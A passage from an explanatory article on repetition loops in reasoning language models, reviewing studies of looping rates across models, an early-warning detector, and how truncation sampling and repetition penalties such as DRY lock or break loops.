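| R1-Distill-Qwen, 32 billion | 14.0% | 36.0% |
| Qwen3, 8 billion | 18.9% | 10.4% |
| Qwen3, 14 billion | 22.0% | 5.4% |
| Qwen3, 32 billion | 26.4% | 4.3% |
| Qwen3 base model, 8 billion | 20.6% | 1.7% |
| Qwen2.5 Instruct, 32 billion | 24.8% | 0.6% |
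| Gemini 2.5 Pro, thinking | 5.0% | 0.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.1, thinking | 4.4% | 0.3% |

Statement loops were rare in base and instruction-tuned models, which supports the view that training on chains of thought encourages them. Numerical loops were common at every stage of training, so they need a different explanation. Duan and colleagues point to calculations whose results naturally repeat. In a long division such as 1/7 = 0.142857142857…, each digit of the loop is correct, and the model's only mistake is not stopping at the requested length.

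Duan and colleagues found no significant link between looping and either model size or distillation, which seems to contradict Pipis and colleagues. Separating the two kinds of loop largely resolves the disagreement about size. Statement loops were rarer in larger models in both families in the table. Numerical loops were more common in larger Qwen3 models but showed no clear trend with size in the R1-Distill models. The two trends in Qwen3 nearly cancel, so its combined rates were 29%, 27% and 31% from the smallest model to the largest.

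The disagreement about distillation is harder to settle. The strongest counterexample, the distilled model DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, has statement loops in only 6.3% of its answers. This low rate shows that distilled models do not always loop a lot, but Pipis and colleagues claim only that a student can loop more than its own teacher.

Statement loops seem to begin before the text repeats word for word. Duan and colleagues sorted the sentences of each looping answer into 200 groups by their hidden states, and found that the answer started to cycle through the same few groups while the wording still varied. Words such as "But" and "Wait" became unusually frequent shortly before the exact repetition. They conclude that a model loops when it can neither solve a problem nor give up, which fits well with the idea of a hard step beside an easy one. However, they only compared 50 looping answers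 with 50 normal ones, and did not test whether removing words such as "But" and "Wait" would stop the loops.

They also built an early warning. A classifier gives each sentence a score x for how much its hidden state resembles those found in loops, and the program keeps a running total:

Sᵢ = max(0, Sᵢ₋₁ + xᵢ − r)

Here r is the average score in normal answers, so the total grows only when the scores stay above normal. If the total remains above a threshold for several sentences, the program raises an alarm. Across eight models, the program caught 64% to 76% of the statement loops before the exact repetition began, typically about 40 to 50 sentences ahead. It also raised false alarms in 24% to 34% of normal answers. About half of the test answers contained loops, far more than in ordinary use. If only 5% of answers looped, and a detector caught 72% of them but raised false alarms in 30% of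 normal answers, about eight of every nine alarms would be false.

### What is known about closed models

The closed commercial models Gemini and Claude also loop, at least on prompts designed to cause loops. Duan and colleagues found no loops in either model on the 30 problems of the 2025 AIME. A comparison with the open models is imprecise, because the researchers chose the settings for those models but ran the closed ones with their providers' defaults. If a provider shows only a summary of the chain of thought, the researchers may also miss loops in the full version.

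All the closed models in the test date from 2025, so their looping rates are weak evidence about the leading models of 2026. Outsiders also can't use the rates to determine why the closed models loop, because they have neither the models' probabilities nor their training text. The argument from the gap between student and teacher therefore relies on open models with at most 32 billion parameters.

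### How truncation removes the way out

The samplers that developers recommend usually combine a temperature with truncation. Chen and Wang (2026), in *When Do Repetition Loops Lock?*, leave aside why a loop starts and ask when a model can still get out of it. As long as the text keeps repeating, the context at each step is fixed in advance, so one can calculate the probability of every further copy. If Q₁ is the probability of completing the next copy, Q₂ that of completing the one after it, and so on, then

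P(at least m more copies) = Q₁ × Q₂ × … × Qₘ

Suppose a repeated passage has 20 tokens, and the model gives each of them a probability of 0.95. Under plain sampling, the model completes the next copy with probability 0.36, and the chance of ten more copies is about 1 in 30,000. Under top-p sampling at 0.9, the repeated token alone reaches the threshold at every step, so truncation removes all the alternatives and the loop never ends. Chen and Wang call a position locked when the sampler leaves only the repeated token, which never happens under plain sampling. With p above one half, top-p sampling locks a position exactly when the model gives the repeated token a probability of at least p.

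A low temperature makes this worse if the software applies it before truncation, as one widely used program does by default. At temperature 0.7, an original probability of about 0.82 is enough to make a token the only one that top-p sampling at 0.9 can choose.

Chen and Wang tested how often real models reach such probabilities by feeding up to 200 copies of sentences and other short passages to eleven instruction-tuned models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters. With top-p sampling at 0.9, between 71% and 100% of the passages were still locked over the last ten copies, depending on the model. Half of the sentences had locked at every position after 5 to 71 copies.

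A loop can be practically endless without locking. The researchers had Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B each write 360 structured outputs, such as tables, lists and JSON records, with a limit of 3,000 tokens. The table shows how many outputs looped until they reached the limit.

| Decoding | Qwen3-4B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended settings, with truncation | 59 | 54 |
| Temperature 0.6, no truncation | 53 | 40 |
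| Temperature 1, no truncation | 24 | 0 |

Removing truncation helped only a little, so the low temperature must account for many of the loops. With plain sampling at temperature 1, Llama produced only 47% of the requested items, down from 66% with the recommended settings, although Qwen produced slightly more. Truncation worsens log loss on human text, as the comparison of generated text with the corpus showed, but sampling without it can also make a model less useful.

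Decoding causes the lock, which can occur whether or not the learned probabilities are right. The lock also makes the results of Pipis and colleagues at temperatures between 0 and 1 harder to interpret, because they kept each model's recommended truncation. Their comparison under greedy decoding avoids this problem.

### Penalties that stop growing

A repetition penalty can let a model escape a loop, but only if it is strong enough. Many penalties subtract a number from the scores of tokens that have already appeared. If that number has an upper limit, the penalty only raises the probability at which top-p sampling always picks the repeating token. With top-p at 0.9, a penalty of at most 1 raises this threshold to 0.961, and one of at most 3 raises it to 0.9945. After many copies, the models often gave the repeating token a probability above even these thresholds.

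In ten of Chen and Wang's eleven models, a fixed penalty of 1 on every token already used left 77% to 100% of the passages locked in a loop. A penalty of 0.5 for each occurrence of a token within the last 64 tokens left 56% to 99% locked, because the 64-token window limited how large the penalty could grow. When the penalty counted all earlier occurrences, it kept growing, and no passage stayed locked.

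A popular penalty called DRY, short for "don't repeat yourself", looks for repeated sequences. If a token would extend a copied run of M tokens, DRY lowers its score by

0.8 × 1.75^(M−2)

for M of 2 or more. This grows very fast, but DRY starts counting again after every line break, colon, quotation mark or asterisk, because people who use these marks for formatting need to repeat what stands between them. A JSON record is full of such marks. If the longest stretch between two of them is six tokens, the penalty can never exceed 4.3, however often the record has repeated.

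Chen and Wang tested this by inserting colons into sentences at regular intervals. With six-token stretches between colons, 61% of the passages that had locked without DRY stayed locked with it, compared with 0.2% for eight-token stretches. In ordinary generation with six models, none of the 199 loops that occurred despite DRY had a stretch longer than seven tokens.

Their remedy is a second penalty based on how often the same continuation has already followed the same 24 tokens, including any punctuation. The penalty triples with each further occurrence. They tested it on 1,800 structured outputs from five models and measured accuracy on mathematics problems with two models.

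| Penalty added to the recommended settings | Outputs that loop until the limit | Accuracy in mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| None | 319 | Baseline |
| DRY | 150 | 2.5 to 14.2 points lower |
| DRY and the count | 0 | No lower than with DRY |
| The count alone | 1 | About the same as the baseline |

DRY harms mathematical reasoning because a derivation has to reuse its expressions, and DRY penalizes even short matches. The count alone avoids most of this damage because it takes effect only after long passages have recurred several times. For the same reason, it would react late to a statement loop that starts by repeating the same ideas in different words. It also doesn't give the model the idea it is missing. In the star-shaped network, penalizing the jump back would push the model out of the root, but the model would still have to guess among the five exits.

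The count also doesn't distinguish correct repetition from unwanted repetition. When users asked for a text to be repeated several times word for word, the models completed more than 90% of the requests with the recommended settings, but only about 10% with DRY, with or without the count. On a stricter set of 160 copying requests, the two models succeeded 126 and 120 times without any penalty, 76 and 62 times with the count alone, and 29 and 17 times with DRY.
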